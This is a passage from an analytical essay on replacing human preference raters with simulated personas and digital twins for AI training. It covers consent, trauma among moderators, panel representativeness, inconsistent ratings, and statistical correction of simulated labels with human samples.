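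Developers can most easily get consent from people whose own interviews they use to make digital twins. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got consent from the people behind the 1,052 twins described earlier. They paid each person $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments, and $30 for repeating the surveys and experiments. With Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-4o, and survey answers added to the interviews, the twins matched 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, while people matched 79.5% of their own answers when they took it again. What people agreed to matters more as their twins become this accurate.

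The team spent over six months working on the consent procedure with its university's review board, because a two-hour life story is hard to make anonymous. It told participants that it would use their data to build models of how they might behave or answer surveys, and that other researchers might get access, but only for academic purposes. It replaced their names with pseudonyms, but warned that personal details could still leak and that future models might infer more from the same data. Participants can withdraw at any time, even after the study. The team promised to do its best to honor removal requests for 25 years, and to tell participants about changes in the model's capabilities that affect their privacy.

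These consent terms are unusually thorough, and they limit use of the data to academic research. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behavior, but the terms still prevent commercial use. A developer who wanted these twins to rate answers for a commercial assistant would need new permission. Park and colleagues describe rights over the data but not over what the twin says, so a participant can have her data removed but has no procedure for correcting a twin that gets her views wrong.

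The participants agreed only to simulations of themselves. When a developer prompts a model to answer as a typical Methodist or a typical Kenyan, that group has not agreed to be simulated, so its members have no consent to withdraw.

### The argument from missing consent

Critics often say that nobody consented, so the simulated rater cannot stand in for anyone. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

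1. A preference dataset may use people's judgments only with their consent.
2. A simulated panel uses the judgments of the target population.
3. The target population did not consent.
4. A panel that uses people's judgments without the consent it needs cannot stand in for them.
5. Therefore, the simulated panel cannot stand in for the target population.

Premise 1 is reasonable for human raters, and premise 3 is true of nearly every simulated panel. The problem is premise 2, because the population hasn't made any judgments. The model produced the panel's judgments, and the developer offers them as a prediction of what people would choose. A critic could only save the argument by extending premise 1 to predictions, which would mean that nobody could estimate what a group prefers without the group's consent.

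That principle would rule out a lot of ordinary research. *Physical Activity Frequency and Depression in the Spanish Population* (2022) used anonymous, public data from a 2020 health survey. The survey's organizers had told participants by letter that they were included and that their data would stay confidential. The later researchers didn't ask them again, and didn't have to. According to *How to conduct an individual participant data meta-analysis* (2025), the Cochrane Collaboration advises that researchers who pool de-identified data from earlier studies don't need new consent if they use the data for its original purpose.

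The principle would even rule out surveys in which every participant consents. A pollster who interviews 1,000 South Africans publishes a figure for tens of millions of adults, almost none of whom consented. The participants' consent covers only the use of their own time and answers. The pollster doesn't need consent from everyone else, because he or she has no duty to them to refrain from estimating what they think.

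A critic could reply that a survey at least starts with people who agreed to answer, while a persona may depend on text that its writers never offered for research. This difference is real, but it concerns sources, and a developer could largely address it by using a model trained only on text whose writers had agreed and building personas from the records of consenting survey participants. Even then, the target population as a whole wouldn't have consented.

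The argument is much stronger against a developer who claims that the panel speaks for people. "60% of South African adults prefer the answer with a warning" is an estimate, but "South Africans have accepted the warnings" treats that estimate as a decision they made. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, one person can speak with another's authority only if the other has transferred it, and no South African has transferred any to the panel. The lack of consent therefore defeats the developer's claim, however accurate the model is.

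If a woman in Durban says she hates the warnings, the estimate of 60% can still be right, since it already allows for people like her. But she can fairly reject any claim that the panel has agreed to the warnings for her.

A human sample doesn't have this authority either. A thousand randomly chosen South Africans can report their own preferences, but no one has appointed them to decide for their neighbors.

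### A twin whose original has a veto

Suppose the nurse in Durban can read every choice her twin makes and strike out any she disagrees with. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) already uses a similar procedure, in which a model simulates real users of coding agents based on recordings of their sessions. Participants read the replayed sessions side by side, mark each message from the "simulated you" and rate the simulation as a whole. They spend about 30 minutes on the study, plus a wait while the replays run.

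If the nurse reads and approves each choice the twin proposes, the approved choices are her ratings. Faden and Beauchamp say it doesn't matter where a proposal came from, as long as the person authorizes it autonomously.

Reviewing 10,000 choices at 20 seconds per comparison would take her more than 55 hours, so the developer might as well have asked her directly. She could instead check 200 of them in a little over an hour and let the twin make the rest. Faden and Beauchamp's account allows this, because people can authorize others to act within general guidelines. Her permission would cover choices on similar questions until she withdrew it. But she wouldn't have made the other 9,800 choices herself, and the dataset should show which of the 10,000 she checked.

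If the nurse never uses her veto, that is also weak evidence that she approves, since she may have stopped reading. Some writers on consent accept silence as agreement only where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient doesn't protest at an approaching syringe. People may also trust their twins too much. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study in which people helped design AI agents that hold their preferences, has the subtitle "Participation may drive overtrust". Under its consent terms, participants had one month to withdraw, and the data of anyone who did would be deleted. The terms also listed misrepresentation by the AI as a risk. A month may be enough for a short study, but the nurse would need much longer if a developer planned to use her twin for years.

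### A persona built from an old public survey

A developer can also build a persona from the records of someone who doesn't know the persona exists. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers give a language model a survey participant's demographics and any earlier answers, and tell it to respond "as this specific person would".

Suppose a voter in a 2012 US election survey agreed to answer questions about politics and to let researchers use her answers anonymously. A developer now puts those answers in a model's prompt and has the model choose between two replies to a question about children and chatbots.

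Applying Manson and O'Neill's test means identifying which duty the developer might be breaking. The developer hasn't broken the promise of confidentiality if the data stay anonymous, but using the record to train a commercial product would break a promise if the survey's terms allow only academic research. Cochrane's advice doesn't settle the matter, since it covers reuse for the same purpose, and training an assistant is a new one. Manson and O'Neill doubt that researchers should have to get fresh consent each time they reuse data, and would look at what the developer is doing with the information.

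Combining thousands of simulated personas to estimate what Americans prefer is fairly close to what a voter agreed to when she answered a survey in 2012. Publishing one persona's answer as the opinion of survey participant 2,417 goes beyond that agreement, because it attributes to her a view on a subject nobody asked her about.

She can't withdraw either, since the anonymity that protects her may prevent anyone from finding her record. That is tolerable when her record makes almost no difference to an estimate. But a developer can't claim she is taking part in a decision about chatbots when she doesn't know about it and can't withdraw.

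### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Medicine offers the best precedent for letting a prediction of someone's wishes decide what happens to them. Most people don't write down which treatments they would want if they lost the ability to decide, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025). If they lose it, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for them. In many places the surrogate must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else.

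*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and the moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. A systematic review found that surrogates got the factual question wrong about a third of the time.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and wishes in imagined medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with similar characteristics is to want a treatment. For example, it might estimate that 70% of people like this patient would refuse a ventilator.

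As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) explains, critics object that such a decision should reflect the patient's own values, which correlations with age, race or income don't. Persona prompts that infer a person's views from group membership face the same complaint. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model trained further on the patient's own data, possibly including social media posts. This would effectively be a digital twin. Critics have attacked this version as well. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), its proposers accept that some of the concerns have weight, but deny that these are reasons not to develop the tool.

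Even a perfect tool would answer only the factual question. Surrogates keep their authority despite often being wrong, so that authority can't come from accuracy. It comes from the law, the patient's choice of surrogate, or their relationship. Accuracy doesn't create authority either. If a competent patient refuses an operation, doctors must respect the refusal even if a highly reliable model predicts that she would be glad to have had it. Similarly, even if a predictor might identify a patient's wishes more accurately than her sister does, her sister would still have the right to decide.

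Substituted judgment is also a last resort. Doctors rely on it when the patient can't answer and somebody has to decide. Most South African adults can answer, and a developer can usually wait until they do. Saving a dollar or so per comparison isn't urgent. Even in medicine, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favors digital tools that help people choose over tools that infer their preferences.

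Deciding for someone else is harder to justify in research than in clinical care. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* (2026) points out that a surrogate in a clinic often chooses between treatments, while in research the choice is generally whether the patient takes part at all. A doctor may have reason to think one treatment is better for the patient, but rating chatbot answers would do the patient little direct good.

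The medical precedent fits best when the people concerned can't answer. Suppose a care home wants to adapt an AI assistant to a resident with advanced dementia. A prediction of her preferences, based on what she used to say and enjoy, could help her daughter choose the settings. The daughter would still make the decision, and it would apply only to her mother.

### Wronging a group when no member is identifiable

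Consent rules protect individuals. A persona described only as a Deaf woman in her forties may not match any particular person, so using it might seem to wrong no one.

But members of the group can be harmed. Whitney and Norman draw on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who stresses that data about one person also reveal something about others who share a relevant characteristic. A company can use what a few people disclose to draw conclusions about many who disclosed nothing. If a simulated panel wrongly suggested that Deaf people prefer simplified English, an assistant might simplify its answers for every user it took to be Deaf. In Kapania and colleagues' study, Cameron had GPT-4 play a low-income Latina student on her way to an Ivy League university. She found that its answers focused on what the student's community lacked and overlooked its strengths.

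Those harms come from errors, or from how a developer uses a prediction. A group can also object when the prediction is right. Suppose someone sends a city council a petition in the name of a neighborhood's residents without asking any of them. The petition identifies nobody, and it may match what most residents think. They can still object, because the council now believes it has heard from them and may see no reason to ask. Nikita, another of the 19 researchers, feared that decision-makers would similarly rely on a distorted simulation of trans people instead of hearing from them directly.

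The residents' complaint depends on their right to be heard about their neighborhood, whether or not anyone can identify them individually. They would have had much less to complain about if the petition had instead been a report estimating that 60% of residents want a new bus stop, with an explanation of how that figure was reached.

It is harder to say who could have given permission on a group's behalf. A tribal council, a trade union or an association of Deaf people may have procedures for making decisions for their members. Women in their thirties have no such body. None of them can consent for the rest, and if researchers needed every one to agree, a single refusal would stop even the most careful survey. Developers can therefore be expected to get a group's consent only when the group has a legitimate way to give it. For other groups, developers can at least avoid presenting an estimate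 as the group's own decision.

Whitney and Norman suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves, and point to Indigenous peoples' efforts to control their own data. An association of Deaf people, for instance, could build its own personas, correct the ones that members found false, and decide which developers may use them. The personas' answers would still be predictions, but the association would be responsible for them, and members who disliked the result could elect new leaders.

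## Harm to raters and the faults of human panels

Research ethics can also count in favor of simulated raters. Training an assistant to refuse requests for violent or abusive material usually requires someone to read examples of it and mark them as unacceptable. Beneficence, the principle of avoiding harm, gives developers a reason to spare people that job. If a model can apply the written rule as reliably as a careful reader, developers need a justification for still exposing people to the material.

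### What the work does to people

The best measurements of psychological harm come from content moderators, who decide which posts an online platform should remove. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 moderators at international outsourcing firms and 45 people in the United States. About 26% of the moderators in each sample had questionnaire scores that suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% had scores that suggest depression.

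The US sample also included data labelers and other support workers, who did not expect to see much graphic material. In clinical interviews, the moderators' PTSD symptoms were on average 1.5 standard deviations worse than these workers', a very large difference. Moderators were also eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though this ratio is imprecise because it comes from 45 people.

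The study can't show that the material caused all of this. Moderators were about twice as likely to have had major depression at some point, so some may have been vulnerable before they took the job. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of exposure alone does not explain the risk. Employers could probably reduce the harm without replacing anybody, for example by limiting how long people view such material each day.

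The comparison group included data labelers, so labeling is evidently much less risky when the material is harmless. A rater who compares two cake recipes doesn't need to be protected by a simulated substitute. But some people who rate AI answers see disturbing ones. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, researchers interviewed more than 50 data workers, nearly all of whom wrote prompts or evaluated answers for language models. Some of their tasks involved identifying violent or otherwise sensitive answers.

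In January 2025, contract workers filed a class action in California against Scale AI, Outlier AI and a third company (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). They allege that the work caused severe psychological harm and that the companies did not describe the material accurately beforehand. In Kenya, 30 former moderators for Meta are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). These are allegations, so they are weaker evidence than the clinical interviews.

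*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence of the terms on which moderators work. The seven researchers, five of whom belong to a moderators' union, used European data-protection law to request five African workers' records from two outsourcing companies, Teleperformance and Sama. Four workers received a contract or appointment letter, and two also received their nondisclosure agreements, which nobody had given them when they were hired.

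One Teleperformance worker, whose job title was "Swahili customer service representative", heard at hiring that the job would only involve translating text, but ended up moderating content. The only description of duties the team obtained did not use the words "content moderation" or mention traumatic material. The worker earned 30,000 shillings a month (about $230) for at least 45 hours a week, or a little over a dollar an hour. Sama's nondisclosure agreements covered almost anything about the company's operations, lasted five years after the job ended, and let the company seek a court order against a worker who spoke out.

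Five workers are not a representative sample, and they moderated posts rather than comparing an AI assistant's answers. But the documents came from the companies, so the terms are hard to dispute.

### When inclusion means more exposure

Protecting people from harm can conflict with including them. In a workshop for *Queering the Audits* (2026), four participants examined how companies label data for content moderation. They noted that queer labelers face concentrated hatred of people like themselves, on top of the stigma they already live with. A developer who wants to know which posts queer people find hateful has a good reason to include queer labelers, but doing so exposes them to many hateful posts.

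Simulated raters would spare people exposure to harmful material, and for some tasks they would be good enough. If the rule is to flag posts that contain any of 200 listed slurs, the rater's identity doesn't matter and a model should do the work. If the dataset is supposed to show which jokes queer people find acceptable, the developer needs to ask some of them, because models often misjudge the views of particular groups. That can justify asking a modest number of people who know what they will see, can stop at any time and have support afterward, but not having them label the whole dataset.

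So far, automation may have concentrated the harm on fewer people. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as routine labeling is automated, people increasingly get the sensitive tasks, such as labeling hate speech or material about trauma. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that crowdworkers are also less likely than full-time moderators to have a human resources department or mental health support. A developer can save money by having a model compare recipes, but this protects almost no raters if crowdworkers still have to label descriptions of abuse.

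### Who rates

Real human panels vary widely, though critics often compare simulated raters with an ideal one. One of the best-known early panels worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that helped make training on human feedback standard. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of such projects, reports that 53% of them were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree.

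OpenAI chose these raters partly because they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. That is a sensible way to hire people to apply a company's standards, so the pool was suited to rule labels. But it was a badly skewed sample of any population, because the screening removed people who disagreed with the researchers. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, partly because of how OpenAI selected them. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information on raters for GPT-4 and later work.

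*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has a much broader panel of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38. Its panel includes samples from the United States and Britain that roughly match each country's census by age, sex and ethnicity. Even so, 65% of all participants were white, about half were not religious, and only 31 were Muslim. Israelis made up 94% of the participants from the Middle East. All 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from one online platform.

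Kirk and colleagues also used their data to test how much a panel's make-up matters. They repeatedly drew small panels of Americans, used each panel's average ratings to choose one of 21 language models, and then checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population as a whole, but these suited non-white Americans less well than the models chosen by mixed panels. A good overall result can therefore hide a human panel's failure to serve a minority, just as it can with a simulated panel.

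The newer Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected it for Meta from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). At least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ.

| | InstructGPT | PRISM | Community Alignment |
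|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | about 40 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin | mainly Southeast Asia and the US | 75 countries of birth | 5 countries |
| Selection | agreement with researchers, among other tests | regional quotas and two census-matched samples | hired in five countries, with a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |

Better recruitment doesn't help if the candidate answers are too similar. When a bereaved person asks an assistant for comfort, some users would like it to mention their faith, while others would prefer a secular answer. If both candidate answers are secular, even a perfectly representative panel can't record a preference for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models write answers to 60 everyday prompts, and on average only 15% of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers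 representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Simulated raters choose from the same answers, so they also need more varied ones.

### What raters are told and can take back

PRISM's terms for participants were among the better ones, but even they had limits. Before starting, participants read that taking part was voluntary, that a model might produce biased or harmful language, and that the team would publish their data without their names. They could stop at any time, but they lost the pay for any stage they didn't finish. Participants could take complaints to the researchers and then to the chair of a university ethics committee.

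The consent form described the purpose as research, including future research by others. The dataset's terms of use also let people use it to develop AI systems, and the license on participants' own writing permits commercial use. A participant who agreed to help academics understand chatbots might reasonably be surprised that a company had trained a product on her conversations.

Participants had 14 days after submitting their data to withdraw it. The team also promised to consider later requests and remove entries within 30 days of confirming a person's identity. Neither covers copies that others have already downloaded or models they have trained on the data. As with the nurse's digital twin, removing one person's influence from a trained model would probably require retraining it.

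Commercial raters may know even less about what happens to their data. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). noyb accuses the company of invasive tracking and of making workers pass biometric checks before they can earn money. The complaints also mention unanswered requests for data (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*). Scale AI replies that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. Both accounts could be factually accurate, because a freelancer who needs the income may have little choice but to click "I agree".

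### The same test for hired raters

If simulated raters can't stand in for the public because nobody in it has consented or has any power over the result, the same objection applies to human raters who work under these conditions. Suppose a company hires 40 contractors to apply its guidelines. The assistant's future users didn't choose the contractors and may not know they exist. The contractors can't change the guidelines, don't learn how the company uses their choices, and can't remove those choices from a trained model.

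Like a pollster's participants, the contractors can consent only for themselves, so a critic who points out that they agreed to do the work has not shown that the public consented. Hiring people can also add a wrong that simulation avoids, because a worker, unlike a *PERSONA* profile, can be misled about the job. The Teleperformance worker expected to translate text and did not knowingly agree to moderate content.

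Raters' lack of power is just as serious a problem. Kirk and colleagues call participation in PRISM "thin" because they could ask for people's views but couldn't give them power over the models that companies release. They still see inclusion as valuable, and it improves a preference estimate, but PRISM's participants had very little say in how any assistant behaves.

The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats hiring raters as a way to give the public a say, but it doesn't show that a simulated panel gives the public a say either. It also doesn't affect the advantage in accuracy that a representative human sample has, since that advantage doesn't depend on whether its members have any power.

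### Whether the ratings contain preferences

Accuracy depends on the raters having preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered only because someone asked.

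Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. Other people form a real preference on the spot, but it depends on what the question brings to mind, so "90% survival" and "10% mortality" can lead to different choices. Some answers result from a faulty task or careless reading, and some reflect genuine preferences. Developers usually treat all these answers alike. Ghafouri and colleagues mainly argue that developers should find out which answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

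In PRISM, people rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". An analysis of these ratings found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

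In 44 of these cases, the prompt, answer and model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had already selected these cases for inconsistency, so the result doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. They classified a case as a non-attitude when its content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of generic greetings fell into that category.

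A person's scores can also change while their choices stay the same. Someone might give answers A and B scores of 100 and 80 on Monday, then 50 and 30 on Friday. Both scores fell by 50 points, but the person preferred A each time, and most preference datasets record only which answer was preferred. PRISM participants often rated several answers side by side, so a score may depend on the alternatives shown. Choices aren't perfectly stable either, since people's ratings and rankings in *PRISM-X* didn't always match.

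The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. This is stronger evidence, because rewording a dangerous request doesn't make it harmless.

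Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. On average, the more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to show that the inconsistency biases ratings toward leniency instead of averaging out. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

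What they ask of dataset builders is fairly modest:

- Repeat some items in a later session, to find answers that change from one occasion to the next.
- Ask some questions again in different words.
- Randomize the order in which answers appear.
- Record who rated what, and include several items on the same value, to check whether groups understand words like "helpful" differently.

Developers can then discount answers that contain no preference and fix questions people misunderstand. Repeating only 50 out of 1,000 comparisons would add 5% to the work and show roughly how often people change their minds. A "no preference" button would also help, since survey results can shift a lot when people are allowed to answer "don't know".

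These problems with human panels do not make simulated raters better. If people have no preference between two greetings, a simulated rater would still pick one, and might pick it every time, which could make it look as if people strongly prefer that greeting. Developers also check simulated panels against human ratings, so unreliable human ratings make it harder to tell whether a simulation works.

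### Repairing a human panel

Developers can fix many of these faults by changing how they recruit, pay and inform raters. Community Alignment's raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, compared with a little over a dollar for the Teleperformance worker. Outside pressure can help too. When the research project Fairwork first assessed Sama, the company met none of Fairwork's thresholds for fair work. Sama then made 24 policy changes and reached 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell to 3 by the next assessment, as Tighanimine and colleagues recount.

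This is a good reply to the comparison with simulated raters, but it applies only to panels that someone actually repairs. Engineers can also repair a simulated panel by making its estimates more accurate, but they can't give it fair terms or a share in the decision, because it contains nobody who could benefit. To offer something a simulation cannot, a developer has to do more than hire human raters under the usual contract, for example by inviting them to revise the guidelines and committing to use what they decide.

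Human raters can also refuse a task or complain about it. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns against poor conditions. Workers in Dublin whose employer trains AI for Meta went on strike in January 2026. But according to media reports cited by SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies, some raters of Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. One platform that Google used made workers give up the right to collective legal action.

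Human raters' ability to complain is therefore an advantage, but its value depends on whether they can complain safely and what they can complain about. A strike over pay may improve the raters' lives without changing what the assistant learns. PRISM's participants could comment on their conversations, and one complained that a model never asked any questions back. A developer can learn from such comments that both answers were poor, which no number of choices between them would reveal.

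The broadest reply is that even a flawed answer from a person is evidence about that person. Someone who gives the same greeting three different scores suggests by doing so that they don't care much about greetings. When a persona does this, the developer learns something about the model and still has to ask people before concluding anything about them. Even badly run panels have this advantage, provided the raters do their own work. Kirk and colleagues warned participants that they wouldn't be paid for answers written by a language model, and found no such text in a manual check of 100 samples.

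But evidence about individual raters doesn't by itself show what a population prefers. The InstructGPT contractors' choices could reveal a good deal about 40 people who had passed a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers. A simulated panel checked against a sample of South African adults could well estimate those adults' preferences better than the contractors would.

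## Combining simulated raters with human ones

Developers often compare a simulated panel's answers with real people's on some questions and, if they match well, use the panel alone for new ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't support firm conclusions. They prefer designs that keep some people in the study and use their answers to correct the simulation.

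### Why a good record is not enough

Researchers have offered many kinds of evidence that simulated participants can replace real ones. Some check whether simulated experiments produce effects in the same direction as the human ones, and others ask judges to tell simulated answers from real ones. A few ask the model to explain its choices and check whether the explanation sounds right. The last two tests mostly show that the answers are plausible. Every answer from a simulated panel could sound like something a Kenyan would say, even if the panel gives some answers twice as often as Kenyans do.

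The largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues describe covers 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human data showed none. A model with both rates would be useless for deciding whether an effect exists, because it would produce one about equally often either way.

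Jessica Hullman's blog post about the paper, *Validating language models as study participants*, gives two conditions for replacing human answers directly with simulated ones. First, the model must not have seen the test material during training. PRISM has been public since 2024, so a developer who validates a panel on it may be testing the model's memory. Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to the subject of the study. Suppose a simulated panel matches people on 960 of 1,000 comparisons, or 96%, but all 40 errors are among the 50 comparisons about religion. Almost anything a developer concluded from the panel about religious users would be false.

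Evidence that a simulated rater is accurate also applies only to a particular model at a particular time. Rothschild and colleagues warn that providers update models without notice, and that a model may do well on past surveys because its training data included the results, then do badly on questions that depend on recent events. They rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research. They advise researchers to test a model against people from the target population, on the specific task, and to decide in advance how accurate it must be.

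Hullman and colleagues have no objection to simulation as a first step. A developer could give a simulated panel 2,000 comparisons, pick the 200 that seem to divide it most, and ask people to judge those. If the panel was wrong about some of them, the developer has wasted a few questions but hasn't drawn a false conclusion about anyone.

### Correcting a simulated panel

Prediction-powered inference combines many predictions with a few real measurements. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the method's logic to the difference estimator, a much older tool of survey statistics.

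Suppose a developer wants to know how often South African adults prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. The developer records a preference for the cautious answer as 1 and for the blunt one as 0.

1. A simulated panel labels 10,000 comparisons. Its labels average 0.62.
2. The developer draws 500 further comparisons at random from the same source and gives each to a different randomly chosen adult. These human labels average 0.55.
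3. The simulated panel labels the same 500 comparisons, and its labels average 0.61. On these items it is 0.06 too high.
4. The developer adds the average human-minus-simulated difference to the large simulated average:

$$0.62 + (0.55 - 0.61) = 0.56$$

In general, let $\bar{s}_N$ be the average of the $N$ simulated labels in the large collection, and let $\bar{h}_n$ and $\bar{s}_n$ be the human and simulated averages on the $n$ items that have both. The estimate is

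$$\bar{s}_N + (\bar{h}_n - \bar{s}_n)$$

The simulation can be badly biased without biasing the result. If it were 20 points too high everywhere, the second term would subtract 20 points. Enlarging the simulated panel alone can't remove this error.

How precise the estimate is depends on how often the simulation and the person agree on individual items. If $s$ and $h$ are the simulated and human labels on a single item, the variance is approximately

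$$\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h - s)}{n}$$

With 10,000 simulated labels, the sampling error they contribute is tiny. The error from correcting them against the 500 human labels is small only if the two kinds of label usually match. If they agree on 90% of items, the standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for the human labels alone. If they agree on only 70%, it rises to about 2.5 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by using only the human labels.

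Giving the simulated labels less weight avoids this problem. The developer multiplies every simulated label by a number $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1, in both parts of the formula. At $\lambda = 0$ only the human average is left. With 70% agreement the best weight is about 0.38, which gives

$$0.38 \times 0.62 + (0.55 - 0.38 \times 0.61) \approx 0.554$$

The table shows how weighting affects the standard error, in percentage points. The last column lists the number of human labels that would give the same precision without simulation.

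| Agreement on individual items | Full weight | Best weight | Equivalent human labels at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1,290 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 580 |
| 65% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 540 |
| (500 human labels alone) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 500 |

The 65% row is probably the most realistic for preference data, since GPT-4 agreed with human raters at that rate in *AlpacaFarm*. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more often. When people disagree this much, even an excellent simulation can't reliably predict one person's label, so the gain is small.

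Results from real surveys are similar. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large US surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health, and used census data to make predictions for many more people. Statistical models trained on human answers raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, so a survey of 1,000 people became about as precise as one of 1,070 to 1,120. Language models also raised it, but by less. In the demonstrations that Hullman knows of, the gain never exceeded about 15%, even with far more simulated answers than human ones.

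Whether such gains are worthwhile depends on the price. At one cent each, the 10,500 simulated labels in the example cost $105, which would buy about 80 more human labels at the price Banerjee and colleagues give. At 70% agreement the developer gets roughly the same precision either way, and at 65% hiring people is better. Simulation is a bargain only at around 90% agreement, where it is worth almost 800 extra human labels.

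### What the correction assumes

The guarantee depends on the 500 human items being a random draw from the same collection as the 10,000 simulated ones. Suppose half the collection is everyday questions, on which the simulation is 2 points too high, and half is political questions, on which it is 10 points too high. A random draw would put the average error at about 6 points. A developer who asked people only about everyday questions, perhaps to avoid upsetting them, would subtract 2 points and report 0.60 instead of 0.56, and the standard error would not reflect this bias.

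Discarding items afterward can cause the same problem. If a developer drops the most disputed comparisons, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* did, the remaining ones no longer show how well the simulation performs on divisive questions.

The raters must also be drawn at random. If the 500 labels come from 40 contractors in one city, the method corrects the simulation toward those contractors' judgments. Wei and Zhu present the method as a way to get more precision about the same population, not to show that a sample is representative. If ten people give 50 labels each, the labels aren't independent, so the ordinary formula overstates their precision.

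The method helps least with small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population will contribute about ten of the 500 labels. Even with 90% agreement, the standard error for that group would be about 10 points, so an estimate of 55% would be compatible with anything from 35% to 75%. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that there is no universal threshold for how much human data is enough, because the amount depends on the subgroup and how much its answers vary, among other things.

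Applying the overall correction to every group can leave the group figures wrong. In the earlier example, the panel gave a minority the majority's views, which made the total 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from every group fixes the total, but it puts the minority at 54% when the truth is 30% and makes the majority figure, which had been right, 6 points too low. The developer needs enough labels from the minority itself, which means recruiting its members at a higher rate than everyone else and giving each of their answers less weight in the total.

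Developers may also want to use human labels to train the simulator, which leaves fewer for correction. The same labels can't serve both purposes, because a simulator will look more accurate than it is on answers it has already learned. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compares ways of dividing 1,000 human responses between training and correction. Uncorrected simulations were consistently biased, while correction brought the bias below 5%. The best results came from using 60% to 80% of the responses for correction. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to divide a fixed number of human labels among many questions before anyone has answered them.

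### Choosing whom to ask

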